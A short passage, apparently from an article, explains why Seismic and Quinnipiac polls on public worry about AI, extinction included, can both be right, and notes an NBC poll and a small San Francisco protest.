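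The results are compatible, because Seismic asked people to compare worries and Quinnipiac asked about a single worry. A voter who is very concerned about losing her job, very concerned about her children and somewhat concerned about extinction would count towards Quinnipiac's 73% and still rank extinction last for Seismic. Opinion may also have shifted between 2025 and the autumn of 2026, but the two polls used different questions, so comparing them can't measure a trend.

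People can tell a pollster they are concerned without acting on it. *Transformer* also cites an NBC News poll in which voters' views of AI were more negative, on balance, than their views of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Even so, the crowd at the San Francisco protest that month was small enough to fit into a few railway carriages.
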